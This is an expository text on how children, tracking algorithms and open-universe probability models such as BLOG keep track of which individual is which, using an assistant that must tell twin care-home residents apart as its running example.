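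An attached child might refuse because she suspects that the copy will smell or feel different. Hood and Bloom's other experiment helps to rule out a general distrust of the machine. They put a metal goblet in it and told six-year-olds either that the goblet was special because it was made of precious metal or that it had once belonged to the Queen. The University of Bristol reports that the children valued the copy of the silver goblet as much as the original, but valued the Queen's goblet more than its copy. They seem to have thought that the machine could copy silver but not an object's history.

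Gelman and Echelbarger describe another experiment on object history, in which four- and five-year-olds met two identical Winnie-the-Pooh dolls. One was in the room while the child drew a picture, and the other arrived afterwards. The children said that the second doll didn't know what they had drawn, even though it had the same name and looked the same. In a study of children aged 4 to 12, the mean price they gave was $98 for an ordinary flag pin and $62,657 for President Obama's. A few enormous guesses probably account for much of that gap, but from age five, children valued celebrities' possessions above matching ordinary objects.

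The value often depends on who is judging. In *Young children's preference for unique owned objects*, Gelman and Davidson (2016) offered 36 three-year-olds a choice between an old toy and a newer, more attractive one of the same type. The children preferred the old toy only when it was their own, and they didn't expect the researcher to share this preference. Ownership also affects what other people may do with a thing. In one experiment in *Identical but not interchangeable* (2016), preschoolers said that the victim of a theft could take back her own property, but couldn't take an identical object that belonged to the thief.

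Caring about one object also seems to make children better at following it. Gelman, Noles and Stilwell (2014), in *Tracking the Actions and Possessions of Agents*, showed three-year-olds sets of three objects that were identical or differed only in colour. The experimenter said of one object either "This is yours" or "This is a sarn", then moved all three around while the child watched. Children who heard "yours" later pointed to the right object in 4.50 of 6 trials on average, compared with 2.81 for those who heard "sarn" and 2 expected from guessing. Adults were almost perfect in both conditions. A word such as "sarn" applies to any object of its kind, so a child who hears it has less reason to remember which one the experimenter meant.

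Children may treat a living thing's mind as harder to copy than its body. In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom showed five- and six-year-olds a machine that appeared to duplicate a live hamster. The children thought the duplicate shared more of the original's physical traits than of its memories. When the experimenter introduced the hamster by name, as Dax, about 70% of the children doubted that its mental traits had been copied, according to Scientific American.

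Adults value originals too, but how much varies between cultures. Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues (2014), in *Individualism and the Extended-Self*, asked 241 adults in the United States and India to imagine a perfect duplicating machine and to rate an original and its copy from 0 to 100. American respondents gave President Kennedy's sweater 79 and the copy 29. Indian respondents gave them 60 and 49, a difference that could have been due to chance. In a larger repeat with a sweater from each person's favourite living celebrity, Indian respondents valued the original more than the copy, but by a smaller margin than Americans did. Both groups rated a moon rock and a dinosaur bone well above their copies, and the gap didn't differ reliably between the countries.

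Together, these studies are good evidence that some human preferences are de re and that they appear early in life. An assistant that loses a child's blanket and replaces it with a perfect copy has probably not given the child what she wanted, even if she never finds out. The studies don't show that every preference for an original is reasonable.

### Whether a language model's names refer

If names refer through chains of speakers, it isn't clear whether a language model can be part of one. Some critics think a model's output only seems to be about things, like the messages ancient diviners read in sheep's livers. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* reports an opposing view from the philosopher Steffen Koch. He argues that a model learns "Einstein" from texts whose writers referred to Einstein, and then uses the name as they did. The model therefore inherits the reference, as does a person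 who learned the name along with a false story about the atomic bomb.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that names in a model's output refer, but only because of what people designed the model to do. The essay holds that training uses texts as data about which words tend to follow which, regardless of what the writers referred to. Someone could likewise count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what the philosophers meant. But the designers built the model to give true answers, so its answers can be true or false, as a thermostat's display can be. If a duplicate of the model came into existence by accident, without designers or human texts, its names would refer to nobody.

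The comparison with counting "and" is not very convincing. The count would be the same whatever the books were about, but a model that predicts what comes after "Einstein" has to learn much of what people say about Einstein. The essay itself accepts that training gives the model an implicit grasp of meaning. It also quotes ChatGPT's descriptions of its own workings as support, but these are weak evidence because ChatGPT can produce such descriptions from published documents.

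If passing on a name requires each speaker to intend to refer to the same individual as the speaker before, a model may not qualify. But people rarely form that intention explicitly, as the essay concedes. If it requires only a reliable disposition to keep using the name in the same way, Koch is probably right, at least about well-known names. The essay's alternative, that a model treats names more or less as descriptions, has its own difficulty. If every text in the training data credited Gödel with Schmidt's proof, the model's "Gödel" might refer to Schmidt, unless the designers' intentions overrode the description.

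This dispute is separate from how a model stores who is who, and may matter little for an assistant that receives a name from its users. The essay describes a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an email account. A bank's automated message to "Samuel" refers to the father if he filled in the form, although nobody at the bank has him in mind. In the same way, "Ana" in the assistant's reminder to take a pill refers to the woman the nurse enrolled. Koch could explain this by tracing the name back to the nurse, and the essay's account could explain it by the intentions of the people who run the home. Either way, Bea may still read the reminder and take the pill.

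## Tracking algorithms: matching observations to individuals

Once a nurse has enrolled Ana, the assistant has to keep Ana's label on the right twin as the two women walk around the home. Engineers have worked on this kind of problem since at least the 1970s, at first mainly for the aerospace industry. Their programs, called multi-object trackers, keep a record, or *track*, of each thing they follow. As Vo, Vo and colleagues (2024) explain in *An Overview of Multi-Object Estimation via Labeled Random Finite Set*, a sensor can miss an object or report one that isn't there, and its readings usually don't reveal which object produced them. The tracker therefore has to decide which observation came from which individual, a task called *data association*.

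### One tracking cycle

Suppose a camera reports where people are along a corridor several times a second. After each report, a typical tracker goes through these steps:

1. It predicts where each person should be by now.
2. It rules out nearly impossible matches, such as an observation ten metres from where Ana should be. This step is called gating.
3. It assigns the remaining observations to tracks.
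4. It corrects each track's position, using the observation assigned to it.
5. It starts new tracks for observations that match nobody, and ends tracks that have gone unmatched for too long.

The usual tool for predicting and correcting positions is the *Kalman filter*. It describes a person's position by a best estimate $m$ and a variance $P$, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. In the simplest version the person walks at a known speed $v$, and the prediction after a time $\Delta t$ is

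$$m^- = m + v\,\Delta t, \qquad P^- = P + Q,$$

where $Q$ allows for unpredictable changes of pace. If the camera then reports a position $z$ with error variance $R$, the filter moves its estimate part of the way towards the report:

$$K = \frac{P^-}{P^- + R}, \qquad m = m^- + K(z - m^-), \qquad P = (1-K)P^-.$$

If the filter predicts that Bea is at 4 metres, the camera measures 3 metres, and both variances are 0.5, then $K$ is one half, the new estimate is 3.5 metres and the variance falls to 0.25. This is exact when movement follows linear equations and the errors follow bell curves, but other cases need approximations.

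The variance falls by the same amount whichever woman the camera saw. If the tracker assigns an observation of Ana to Bea's track, its estimate of Bea's position becomes more precise even though the observation was of Ana.

A tracker must also decide when to start and end tracks, which is difficult because a reflection in a window can look like a new resident. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes one solution, used in a Meta model that finds and follows everything in a video matching a short phrase, such as "yellow school bus". The model delays its output by 15 frames, about half a second, and drops a new track if the detector found the object in fewer than half of those frames. If two tracks repeatedly cover the same object, the model removes the newer one.

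### Two people meet in a corridor

Assigning observations is easy when people are far apart. But suppose the tracker predicts Ana at 0 metres and Bea at 4, each with a standard deviation of 1 metre (including the camera's error), and the camera reports people at 1.5 and 2.5 metres. The straight assignment matches Ana to 1.5 and Bea to 2.5, while the crossed assignment swaps them. Both are physically possible, and a gate of three standard deviations would accept both.

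The probability of an observation falls off with the square of its distance from the prediction. If both assignments were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of the straight one are

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{(2.5^2 + 2.5^2) - (1.5^2 + 1.5^2)}{2}\right) = e^{4} \approx 55 \text{ to } 1.$$

Now suppose the women move closer together and the camera measures 1.9 and 2.1. The same calculation gives odds of $e^{0.8}$, or only 2.2 to 1, in favor of the straight assignment. The tracker should still choose it, but that choice would be wrong in 31% of such cases.

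Appearance can help here. Suppose the person at 2.1 is wearing what looks like Ana's cardigan, and this is nine times as likely if the assignment is crossed. If the cardigan and the positions are independent evidence, the odds multiply, and the crossed assignment is favored by about 4 to 1. In the earlier case, the positions favored the straight assignment by 55 to 1, so the same cardigan would only have reduced those odds to about 6 to 1. But if the twins often borrow each other's clothes, 9 to 1 is too high, and a tracker that uses it will make swaps that motion alone would have avoided.

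With ten people there are 3.6 million possible assignments. Trackers commonly use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best one without trying them all.

### What each method keeps

Most simple trackers pick the best assignment and discard the rest. Vo and colleagues name joint probabilistic data association, multiple hypothesis tracking and random finite sets as the three main families of more careful methods. They differ in what they store about the lower-ranked assignments. The table shows what happens after the observations at 1.9 and 2.1 when there is no cardigan to use as a cue.

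| Method | What it keeps | If a clear cue arrives a minute later |
|---|---|---|
| Best single assignment | The straight assignment | The odds are gone, so only a separate check can relabel the tracks |
| Joint probabilistic data association | One blended estimate for each woman | The odds are gone, and the two tracks may have merged |
| Multiple hypothesis tracking | Both histories, weighted 69 to 31 | The crossed history can overtake the straight one |
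| Labelled random finite sets | Both assignments, as parts of one probability distribution over labelled people | The weights shift, and with them the probability of where each label is |

Joint probabilistic data association updates Ana's track with a weighted average of the two observations, $0.69 \times 1.9 + 0.31 \times 2.1 = 1.96$, and Bea's with 2.04. This avoids committing firmly to a wrong match, but it also pulls the tracks together when keeping them apart matters most.

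Multiple hypothesis tracking avoids the blending but takes more storage. Two possible assignments at each meeting make 1,024 histories after ten meetings, so the tracker has to delete the unlikely ones. If it deletes the true history, a later cue can't bring it back.

A random finite set is a set whose members and size are both uncertain, so the method can also handle an unknown number of people. In the labelled version, each person has a position and a permanent label, usually the time the track began plus a number to separate tracks that began together. The leading filter of this type also has to discard unlikely alternatives, but it can handle over a million trajectories. Vo and colleagues call the label a provisional identity. The system can't tell from a label such as "12:03, number 2" that the woman is Ana, so it needs something else to connect the label to Monday's enrolment.

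### How swaps accumulate

Suppose that each time the twins meet, the tracker swaps their labels with probability $p$, independently of earlier meetings. Let $r_n$ be the probability that the labels are right after $n$ meetings. They are right after the next meeting if they were right and stayed put, or if they were wrong and swapped back:

$$r_{n+1} = (1-p)\,r_n + p\,(1-r_n).$$

Each meeting therefore multiplies the distance from one half by $1-2p$, and if the labels start out right,

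$$r_n = \frac{1+(1-2p)^n}{2}.$$

With $p = 0.1$, the labels are right 66% of the time after five meetings and 55% after ten, barely better than chance. Reducing $p$ to 0.01 only slows the decline, to 91% after ten meetings and 68% after fifty. A tracker that keeps only the best assignment will report its labels with the same confidence throughout.

More observations of position don't help once the women have separated. A camera would see one woman by the window and one by the door whether or not the labels had swapped, so seeing them there doesn't change the odds. To recover the identities, the tracker needs a cue that differs between the twins, such as a wristband, a voice or a limp. Position can be such a cue if, for example, Ana nearly always goes back to room 4. After ten meetings, a cue that favours the current labels by 9 to 1 raises the probability that they are right from 55% to 92%.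 The same cue applies to both labels, because if one woman is Ana, the other must be Bea.

But such a cue shows only who is who now. If, after ten meetings, a wristband reveals a swap, it doesn't show at which meeting the swap happened, so the assistant may be unable to determine which twin took a pill at noon.

A system can represent this kind of doubt directly by keeping a probability for every way of matching names to tracks. *Inferring Rankings Using Constrained Sensing* (2009) describes this approach, called identity management, and notes that its main difficulty is that the number of matchings grows factorially with the number of individuals. Approximations make the problem manageable. *Sequential Lifted Bayesian Filtering in Multiset Rewriting Systems* (2017) cites work that handled up to 100 individuals with anonymous observations such as radar readings.

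### Scoring a tracker

Researchers test trackers on videos in which people have marked the true position and identity of everything of interest. For many years the main score was MOTA, or multi-object tracking accuracy:

$$\text{MOTA} = 1 - \frac{\text{misses} + \text{false detections} + \text{identity switches}}{\text{true detections}}.$$

The denominator counts every appearance of a real object in a frame. An identity switch occurs when a real person's label differs from the one she had when the tracker last detected her, so one swap between the twins counts as two switches. *HOTA* (Luiten, Ošep and colleagues, 2020) found that for the top ten trackers on a standard pedestrian benchmark, misses and false detections outnumbered identity switches by about 99 to 1 on average, so switches hardly affected the score.

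IDF1 gives identity more weight. It pairs each real person with at most one track for the whole video, choosing the pairs that fit best, and counts only detections within those pairs as correct:

$$\text{IDF1} = \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct} + \tfrac12\,\text{unmatched true} + \tfrac12\,\text{unmatched predicted}}.$$

Luiten and colleagues object that IDF1 can fall when a tracker detects more people correctly. They propose HOTA, or higher order tracking accuracy, which combines a detection score with an association score:

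$$\text{HOTA} = \sqrt{\text{DetA} \times \text{AssA}}.$$

DetA is the number of correct detections divided by the total of correct detections, misses and false detections. AssA is an average over all correct detections. Each correct detection belongs to a person and a track, and its score is the number of frames in which the two coincide divided by the number of detections that belong to either one. The full measure is the average of the results when this calculation is repeated with stricter and looser standards for position.

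The table compares the scores on a hypothetical 100-frame video of Ana and Bea, in which the tracker locates each woman perfectly whenever it detects her. The last column shows how often each woman still has the label she started with.

| What goes wrong | MOTA | IDF1 | HOTA | Original label right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The labels swap after 50 frames | 99% | 50% | 58% | 50% |
| The labels swap after 10 frames | 99% | 90% | 86% | 10% |
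| No swap, but the tracker misses both women in 10 frames | 90% | 95% | 90% | 90% |

MOTA ranks both trackers that confuse the twins above the one that never does. IDF1 and HOTA handle the halfway swap better, but they still score the early swap highly, even though Ana's label is on Bea for 90 frames. Both metrics reward a track for staying on one person, whether or not she is the person the nurse enrolled. An assistant that has to give Ana her medicine also needs to be tested on the measure in the last column.

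MOTA can also fail to count a confusion at all. In an example from Luiten and colleagues, one object appears only in the first frame of a video and another only in the second, and the tracker treats them as the same object. The tracker still gets a perfect MOTA score. It would also get one if Ana left the lounge, Bea came in and the tracker gave Bea Ana's label.

The number of identity switches isn't a good measure of tracking on its own, because a tracker that detects fewer individuals has fewer to confuse. *UGO* (2026) compares its own tracker with SAM 3 on videos of animals and finds that SAM 3 makes fewer switches, partly because it detects fewer of the animals.

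### Trackers in 2025 and 2026

DanceTrack, a set of 100 videos of group dances, is a good test of whether a tracker can tell look-alikes apart, because the dancers often dress alike, move unpredictably and hide one another. *LiAM-SAM* (Francisco, D'Amico and colleagues, 2026) compares its tracker with many others on DanceTrack. The others include ByteTrack, an older tracker that relies mainly on motion, and MOTRv2, a trained neural network. *SAM2MOT* (2025) and LiAM-SAM both build on SAM 2, Meta's earlier video model, which follows an object by storing how it looked in previous frames.

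| Tracker | MOTA | DetA | AssA | HOTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteTrack | 89.6 | 71.0 | 32.1 | 47.7 |
| MOTRv2 | 92.1 | 83.0 | 59.0 | 69.9 |
| SAM 2 with a separate detector | 71.4 | 79.5 | 52.1 | 64.3 |
| SAM2MOT | 88.5 | 79.7 | 72.2 | 75.8 |
| LiAM-SAM | 94.3 | 87.3 | 72.6 | 79.6 |

ByteTrack's association score was only 32, even though its MOTA was nearly 90. With the same detector, LiAM-SAM raised MOTA by less than three points but more than doubled the association score, to 70.6. SAM2MOT's result somewhat overstates its performance, because its developers tuned its thresholds to individual videos.

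Every tracker in the table still scores lower on association than on detection. *PI-MOT* (2026) found the same gap, reporting 83.3 for detection and 60.1 for association. *ARC-SORT* (2026) presents a tracker that needs no training, and says association accounts for the tracker's entire deficit against the best of the trained trackers it considers. The tracker delays committing to uncertain matches, much as multiple hypothesis tracking does, and gains about a point by doing so.

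When two similar dancers overlap, SAM 2 may briefly attend to the wrong one and store her appearance in memory under the other's label, which makes it more likely to keep following the wrong dancer. LiAM-SAM uses Kalman filters to check whether two overlapping tracks have been following separate paths. If they have, it keeps the current frame's view of the less reliable track out of memory, and drops that track if it conflicts with the same object again in the next frame. If they haven't, it treats them as duplicates and drops the newer one. Together with better rules for starting tracks and a longer memory, this cut identity switches on the validation videos from 36,210 to 1,416. The association score improved less, from 55.3 to 72.7, probably because many of the original switches came from short-lived duplicate tracks, while a single lasting swap can lower association for the rest of a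 video.

SAM 3 follows a chosen object through difficult scenes better than SAM 2 does. On MOSEv2, a benchmark with crowds, hidden objects and objects that leave and return, it scored 60.3, compared with 47.9 for SAM 2. On Meta's own benchmark, which requires finding and following everything that fits a phrase, SAM 3 scored between 58 and 70 on a variant of HOTA, while people scored between 71 and 78.

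Carion and colleagues point out that detection and tracking place conflicting demands on SAM 3. To find every resident, a detector should respond to what residents have in common, whereas a tracker has to respond to what sets them apart. SAM 3 therefore has a separate component for each task. But it tracks each object independently, with no shared information to resolve a conflict between two tracks. *REMIND* (2026) argues that this makes trackers built on SAM 2 inherently prone to swapping look-alikes, and proposes assigning all the objects jointly with the Hungarian algorithm.

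Newer models process objects together. Meta reports that *SAM 3.1* (2026) handles up to 16 objects in one pass, which doubles its speed on videos with a moderate number of objects and improves accuracy in crowded scenes. *SAM-MT* (Shen, Liu and Ding, 2026) gives each target its own compact representation, which can draw on the whole scene and on that target's history but not on the other targets. It follows ten targets at more than 36 frames per second and roughly matches SAM 2's accuracy, so the gain so far is mostly in speed.

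Tracking algorithms still struggle with long absences. *SAM3Dual* (2026), a system based on SAM 3, came third in a MOSEv2 competition but still picks the wrong object when the target disappears and reappears elsewhere while a look-alike is in view. The look-alike also matches the system's record of the target's appearance.

These mistakes are also hard to catch afterwards. *Evidence-Driven Failure Diagnosis and Recovery for Video Object Segmentation* (2026) trains a model to detect when SAM 3 fails, and finds that switches to a similar object are the hardest failure to detect. A frame in which the tracker has accurately outlined Bea looks like a success unless the checker can compare her with a reference picture of Ana. Natural examples are rare, so the training set supplements 2,405 real switches with 5,036 artificial ones. With identical twins, even the reference picture may not be enough,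 and the checker would need the wristband.

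## Probability models with an unknown number of objects

A tracker follows people who are mostly in view, but an assistant often has only scattered evidence, such as a photograph, a name on a form and a face in a doorway, and must work out how many people it came from. *Identity uncertainty* is uncertainty about whether two observations or names belong to the same individual. *Record linkage* is the task of deciding which records in a database concern the same person or thing. A system can wrongly split one person into two or merge two people into one. *Nonparametric Bayesian Logic* (Carbonetto, Kisyński and colleagues, 2005) gives examples from lists of scientific papers, where "J.F.G. de Freitas" and "Nando de Freitas" are the same author, but two authors share the name "David Lowe", one in computer vision and one in quantum field theory.

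### Relational models and their two assumptions

A *Bayesian network* is a probability model with a fixed list of variables and a rule for how each depends on others. A network for the care home would need separate variables for Ana's infection, Ana's fever, Bea's infection and so on. In a *relational model*, each rule applies to every object of a type, so a single rule about infection and fever covers all the residents.

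Milch and Russell (2007), in *First-Order Probabilistic Languages*, describe a conference that accepts 80% of papers by brilliant researchers and 30% of papers by others. If 20% of researchers are brilliant, one accepted paper raises the probability that its author is brilliant to 40%, and two accepted papers by the same author raise it to 64%. But if the two papers are by different people who share a name, the probability for each is 40%. The model can't infer whether the papers share an author, because the list of researchers and the author of each paper are given in advance.

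Most relational languages assume that different names refer to different objects (*unique names*) and that every object has a name (*domain closure*). Stuart Russell's *Unifying Logic and Probability* (2015) gives an example in which the only known facts are that Bill is William's father and Junior's father. Under both assumptions, Bill has exactly two children. Without them, he may have one child with two names, or any number of additional children. Real databases often violate the unique names assumption. In 2002, the citation index CiteSeer listed more than 120 distinct books by Russell and his co-author Peter Norvig because it counted different citations of the same book as different books.

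A modeller can get around domain closure by listing every object that might exist and adding a variable for whether each one exists. But the list still has to be long enough, and the modeller has to ensure that objects that don't exist have no effect on those that do.

Some relational models are also sensitive to how many objects they contain. Markov logic, a popular language, scores possible worlds with weights instead of stating probabilities directly. In an example from Milch and Russell, someone fits such weights to data with one paper per researcher and then applies them to a researcher with two. The probability that she is brilliant drops from 20% to 6% before anyone knows whether the conference accepted either paper.

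### Building a world in BLOG

An *open-universe* model drops both assumptions. It assigns probabilities to possible worlds that can differ in which objects exist and which object a name refers to. The best-known language for writing such models is BLOG (short for Bayesian logic), which Milch, Marthi, Russell and colleagues introduced in *BLOG* (2005).

The standard example is an urn with an unknown number of balls. Someone draws a ball, notes its colour, puts it back and draws again. In this version there are one to four balls, each number being equally likely. Each ball is blue or green with equal chance, and the observer misreads the colour 20% of the time. In slightly simplified notation, the model is:

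```
guaranteed Draw: Draw1, Draw2
#Ball ~ 1, 2, 3 or 4, equally likely
TrueColour(b) ~ blue 0.5, green 0.5
BallDrawn(d) ~ any ball, equally likely
SeenColour(d) ~ TrueColour(BallDrawn(d)) 0.8, the other colour 0.2
```

The first line lists the guaranteed objects, which exist in every possible world. Here they are the two draws, because the observer knows they happened. The line beginning with "#" is a *number statement*, which adds objects to the world. The other lines are *dependency statements*, which set the properties of objects and the relations between them.

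One can read the model as a recipe for generating a world at random. For example, the recipe might produce two balls, make ball 1 blue and ball 2 green, draw ball 1 both times and show blue both times. The probability of this world is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

$$\tfrac14 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.01.$$

Number statements can also depend on other objects. In Russell's earthquake example, each geological region contains its own random number of houses. BLOG records where each object came from, as in "the third house in region 2", so that only one sequence of steps can produce each world. Otherwise, finding a world's probability would mean adding up the probabilities of all the sequences that lead to it. Milch and colleagues proved that every BLOG model defines exactly one probability distribution over worlds,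 provided its dependencies contain no cycles.

### Were the two draws the same ball?

If there are $n$ balls, the chance that both draws are the same ball is $1/n$. Averaging over the four possible numbers gives

$$\tfrac14\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac14\right) \approx 0.52.$$

Now suppose both draws look blue. If they were the same ball, the observer either read a blue ball correctly twice or misread a green ball twice, which has probability $0.5 \times 0.8^2 + 0.5 \times 0.2^2 = 0.34$. If they were different balls, each had an independent 0.5 chance of looking blue, so the probability is 0.25. By Bayes' rule,

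$$P(\text{same ball} \mid \text{both look blue}) = \frac{0.52 \times 0.34}{0.52 \times 0.34 + 0.48 \times 0.25} \approx 0.60.$$

The same evidence changes the probable number of balls:

| Number of balls | Probability before the draws | Chance that both draws look blue | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.340 | 0.286 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.295 | 0.248 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.280 | 0.236 |
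| 4 | 0.250 | 0.273 | 0.229 |

If one draw had looked blue and the other green, the chance that they were the same ball would have fallen to 0.41. It would have stayed above zero because the observer might have misread one of the colors.

Two blue draws are weak evidence that the same ball was drawn twice, because half of all balls are blue. KU Leuven's *Urn-ball Model with Poisson Prior* also has one to four balls, but each has only a one-in-ten chance of being green, and the observer never misreads a colour. Two green draws therefore raise the chance that they were the same ball from 0.52 to 0.92. For the same reason, two hospital records with the same rare surname are more likely to belong to one patient than two records with the same common surname.

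### How people answer such questions

*Object discovery and identification* (Kemp, Jern and Xu, 2009) tested whether people reason in roughly this way. Its model resembles the urn model above, but allows up to 1,000 balls and gives smaller numbers a higher probability.

In the first experiment, 12 adults watched a robotic arm on a screen draw balls from an urn and put them back. Each ball had a serial number visible only under ultraviolet light. When the light revealed the same ball at every draw, participants grew more confident each time that the next ball would be that one. When it revealed a different ball at every draw, they grew more confident that the next would be new. The model predicted these changes in confidence, as well as participants' inference that the urn held balls they had not yet seen.

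A popular alternative, the Dirichlet process, did not. In that model, the chance that the next observation comes from a new object is

$$\frac{\theta}{m + \theta},$$

where $m$ is the number of observations so far and $\theta$ is a constant. This chance falls with every draw, even if every ball so far has been new. It also assumes an unlimited supply of objects. This matters beyond psychology, because Carbonetto and colleagues built the Dirichlet process into an extension of BLOG. It spares the modeller from having to state in advance how many objects there might be, which is useful for a database of authors. It would suit a care home with a few dozen residents less well.

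The second experiment tested whether the same participants could learn from balls they never identified. They saw four white draws, which all turned out to be the same ball, and grey draws whose serial numbers stayed hidden. There is probably one grey ball if grey draws are as common as white ones, and more than one if they are three times as common. Participants gave higher estimates in the second case, although the model didn't predict exactly which number they would favour.

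The third experiment asked what people learn about a category when they can't tell its members apart. Two groups of 20 adults each saw 16 draws from an urn of notepads and eggs. Eight of the draws were eggs, all the same size. Each notepad was recognisable, so participants could use the notepads to estimate the number of eggs. The draws suggested to one group that the urn held four eggs, and to the other that it held only one. Seeing one egg eight times provides little evidence of how much eggs of that species vary, so the one-egg group should have accepted a wider range of sizes as belonging to the species. The difference was in the predicted direction, but it was small and not statistically significant.

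These experiments were small, and the model sometimes failed to match participants' judgments. When participants had seen only one serial number, most rated every possible number of balls about equally likely, whereas the model favoured low numbers. The first two experiments are still reasonable evidence that adults can count individuals they have never managed to tell apart. The third concerns a mistake an assistant could easily make. If an assistant sees a feverish woman eight times in a day, it needs to determine whether it has seen one patient or eight before it reports an outbreak.

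### Searching through possible worlds

Once both observed colours are fixed, the urn has only 346 possible worlds, so a computer can add up all their probabilities. This doesn't work for larger models. Russell's earthquake model, with at most three regions and at most four houses in each, has 317,680,374 worlds, and many useful models have infinitely many.

The usual solution is *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, a random walk that visits worlds in proportion to their probability. Milch and Russell (2006), in *General-Purpose MCMC Inference over Relational Structures*, apply it to citation matching, a form of record linkage in which the program has to work out which citations refer to the same publication. Their model generates researchers with names, publications with titles and authors, and then citations with abbreviations and typing errors. The search goes as follows:

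1. Start with any world that fits the observed citations.
2. Pick two similar citations at random. If they refer to one publication in the current world, propose adding a new publication and dividing the citations between the two. If they refer to different publications, propose merging them.
3. Accept or reject the proposed world.
4. Repeat thousands of times. The share of visited worlds in which two citations refer to the same publication is an estimate of the probability that they do.

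If $s$ is the current world and $s'$ the proposed one, the program accepts $s'$ with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{p(s')\,q(s \mid s')}{p(s)\,q(s' \mid s)}\right).$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a world under the model, and $q(s' \mid s)$ is the chance of proposing $s'$ from $s$. The program sometimes accepts a less probable world, which stops it from getting stuck on the first plausible answer. Splits and merges change how many publications exist, so the walk can move between worlds with different objects. The program also saves work by leaving publications that are not cited in the data out of its description of each world, since their titles can't affect the answer.

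Milch and Russell tested this on four sets of citations. They compared their general BLOG program with simple phrase matching and with an earlier program that Hanna Pasula and colleagues had written specially for citations. The two programs used the same kind of search. The table shows the percentage of publications for which each method found exactly the right group of citations. For the two search programs, this percentage is an average over the whole run.

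| Subject of the papers | Citations | Phrase matching | Pasula's program | BLOG program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 349 | 94% | 97% | 95.6% |
| Reinforcement | 406 | 79% | 94% | 78.0% |
| Reasoning | 514 | 86% | 96% | 88.7% |
| Constraint | 295 | 89% | 93% | 90.7% |

The BLOG program did only slightly better than phrase matching, and on the second set only its final answer (82.3%) was better, not its average. Milch and Russell attribute the better results of Pasula's program to its better model of names and citation formats and its more finely tuned proposals. Besides allowing for an unknown number of objects, a model seems to need a good description of how one object can produce different-looking records.

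The general program was also slow. It took 60 to 99 seconds to run 10,000 steps, about five times as long as a version written by hand for the task. For other models, the default search hardly works, because it picks a new value for a variable without using the evidence that depends on it, and then rejects most of the values it picks. *Gibbs Sampling in Open-Universe Stochastic Languages* (Arora, de Salvo Braz and colleagues, 2010) introduced a search that weighs each possible value against that evidence. In a test on radar signals from an unknown number of helicopters and planes, the new search found the right probability in less than a second, while the default was still far from it after 30 seconds.

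Russell's review reports that better compilers have made BLOG more than 100 times faster, but concludes that general-purpose inference "remains too slow" and that most real applications need a specially designed search. One such application is NET-VISA, which looks for seismic events, including nuclear tests, in data from sensors around the world. The number of events is unknown, and 90% of the detections in the data are false alarms. NET-VISA missed 11.1% of 27,294 events of magnitude 3 to 4 in 2009, while the United Nations' automated system missed 27.4%.

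Later work has made some progress on speed. "Lifted" methods reason about whole groups of interchangeable objects at once, but *Exploring Unknown Universes in Probabilistic Relational Models* (2020) explains that they normally need to know which objects exist. *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes* (Ge, Juba and Nilsson, 2025) presents a method that works with an unknown or even infinite set of objects. Its running time grows only as a power of the problem's size because it limits how complicated the rules and proofs can be. Within those limits, it finds the tightest bounds it can prove on a probability, such as "at least 75%", instead of estimating the probability itself. Tighter bounds may require longer proofs, and the running time can then become exponential again.

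Other languages still don't support open-universe models. *Hybrid Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2023) presents a language that lets users write such a model but assigns it no meaning, and suggests borrowing ideas from BLOG to fix this.

### Why a goal can't simply name "object 1"

The numbers that BLOG gives to objects carry no information. If the urn holds two balls and both draws looked blue, ball 1 and ball 2 each have a 75% chance of being blue, but the ball drawn first has an 88% chance. The first draw is evidence about whichever ball it came from, which was equally likely to be ball 1 or ball 2.

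Milch and Russell's program therefore replaces the numbers with temporary labels. A label such as "Pub@A3F" means only that some publication has the properties listed for that label. If the world contains three publications, this description covers three equally probable numbered worlds, one for each publication the label could refer to. To keep the calculation simple, every label must also be the value of an expression such as "the publication that citation 1 cites". This links the label to an observation, and the expression identifies the right publication in every world, whatever its number.

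A utility function needs the same kind of tie. Suppose the assistant has inferred from its sightings that there are two women, and has enough pills for one of them. Consider two possible goals:

$$U_1(w) = 1 \text{ if object 1 has taken her medicine in } w, \text{ and 0 otherwise;}$$

$$U_{\text{photo}}(w) = 1 \text{ if the source of Monday's photograph has taken her medicine in } w, \text{ and 0 otherwise.}$$

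For every world in which the woman in the armchair is object 1, there is an equally probable world in which she is object 2 and everything else is the same. So under $U_1$, giving the pills to either woman has an expected utility of one half, and no evidence about the women can change this. Under $U_{\text{photo}}$, the expected utility of giving the pills to the woman in the armchair is the probability that she is the woman in the photograph. What the assistant sees on her wristband can raise or lower that probability. $U_{\text{photo}}$ therefore expresses the goal about "the person enrolled on Monday" in a form that a probability model can use.

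A program could also store $U_1$ without anyone noticing the problem. If it draws one probable world, finds that Ana is object 1 there, and saves the goal under that number, the goal will look correct. But if it runs the search again the next day, object 1 may be Bea.

Listing Ana as a guaranteed object, so that she exists under her own name in every world, doesn't help much. If the model has the same rules for Ana and Bea, swapping their names throughout doesn't change any probability. Someone still has to add a fact about Ana in particular, for example that Monday's photograph shows her.

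### Give the medicine or ask first?

Suppose the assistant is 90% confident that the woman in the armchair is Ana. Giving her the medicine is worth 10 if she is Ana and −50 if she is Bea. Asking a nurse first subtracts 1 from the value of the outcome. For now, we assume that the nurse is always right and that giving Bea nothing is worth 0.

| Choice | If she is Ana (90%) | If she is Bea (10%) | Expected value |
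|---|---|---|---|
| Give the medicine now | 10 | −50 | 4 |
| Ask, then give it only if she is Ana | 9 | −1 | 8 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Giving the medicine is better than doing nothing, but asking is twice as good. A system that acted as if the most probable world were true would never ask, because in that world the woman is Ana and asking only loses 1. A system has to compare its choices across all the worlds it considers possible.

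If $p$ is the probability that she is Ana, asking beats giving the medicine immediately whenever the expected loss from a mistake exceeds the cost of asking:

$$50(1-p) > 1, \quad \text{or} \quad p < 0.98.$$

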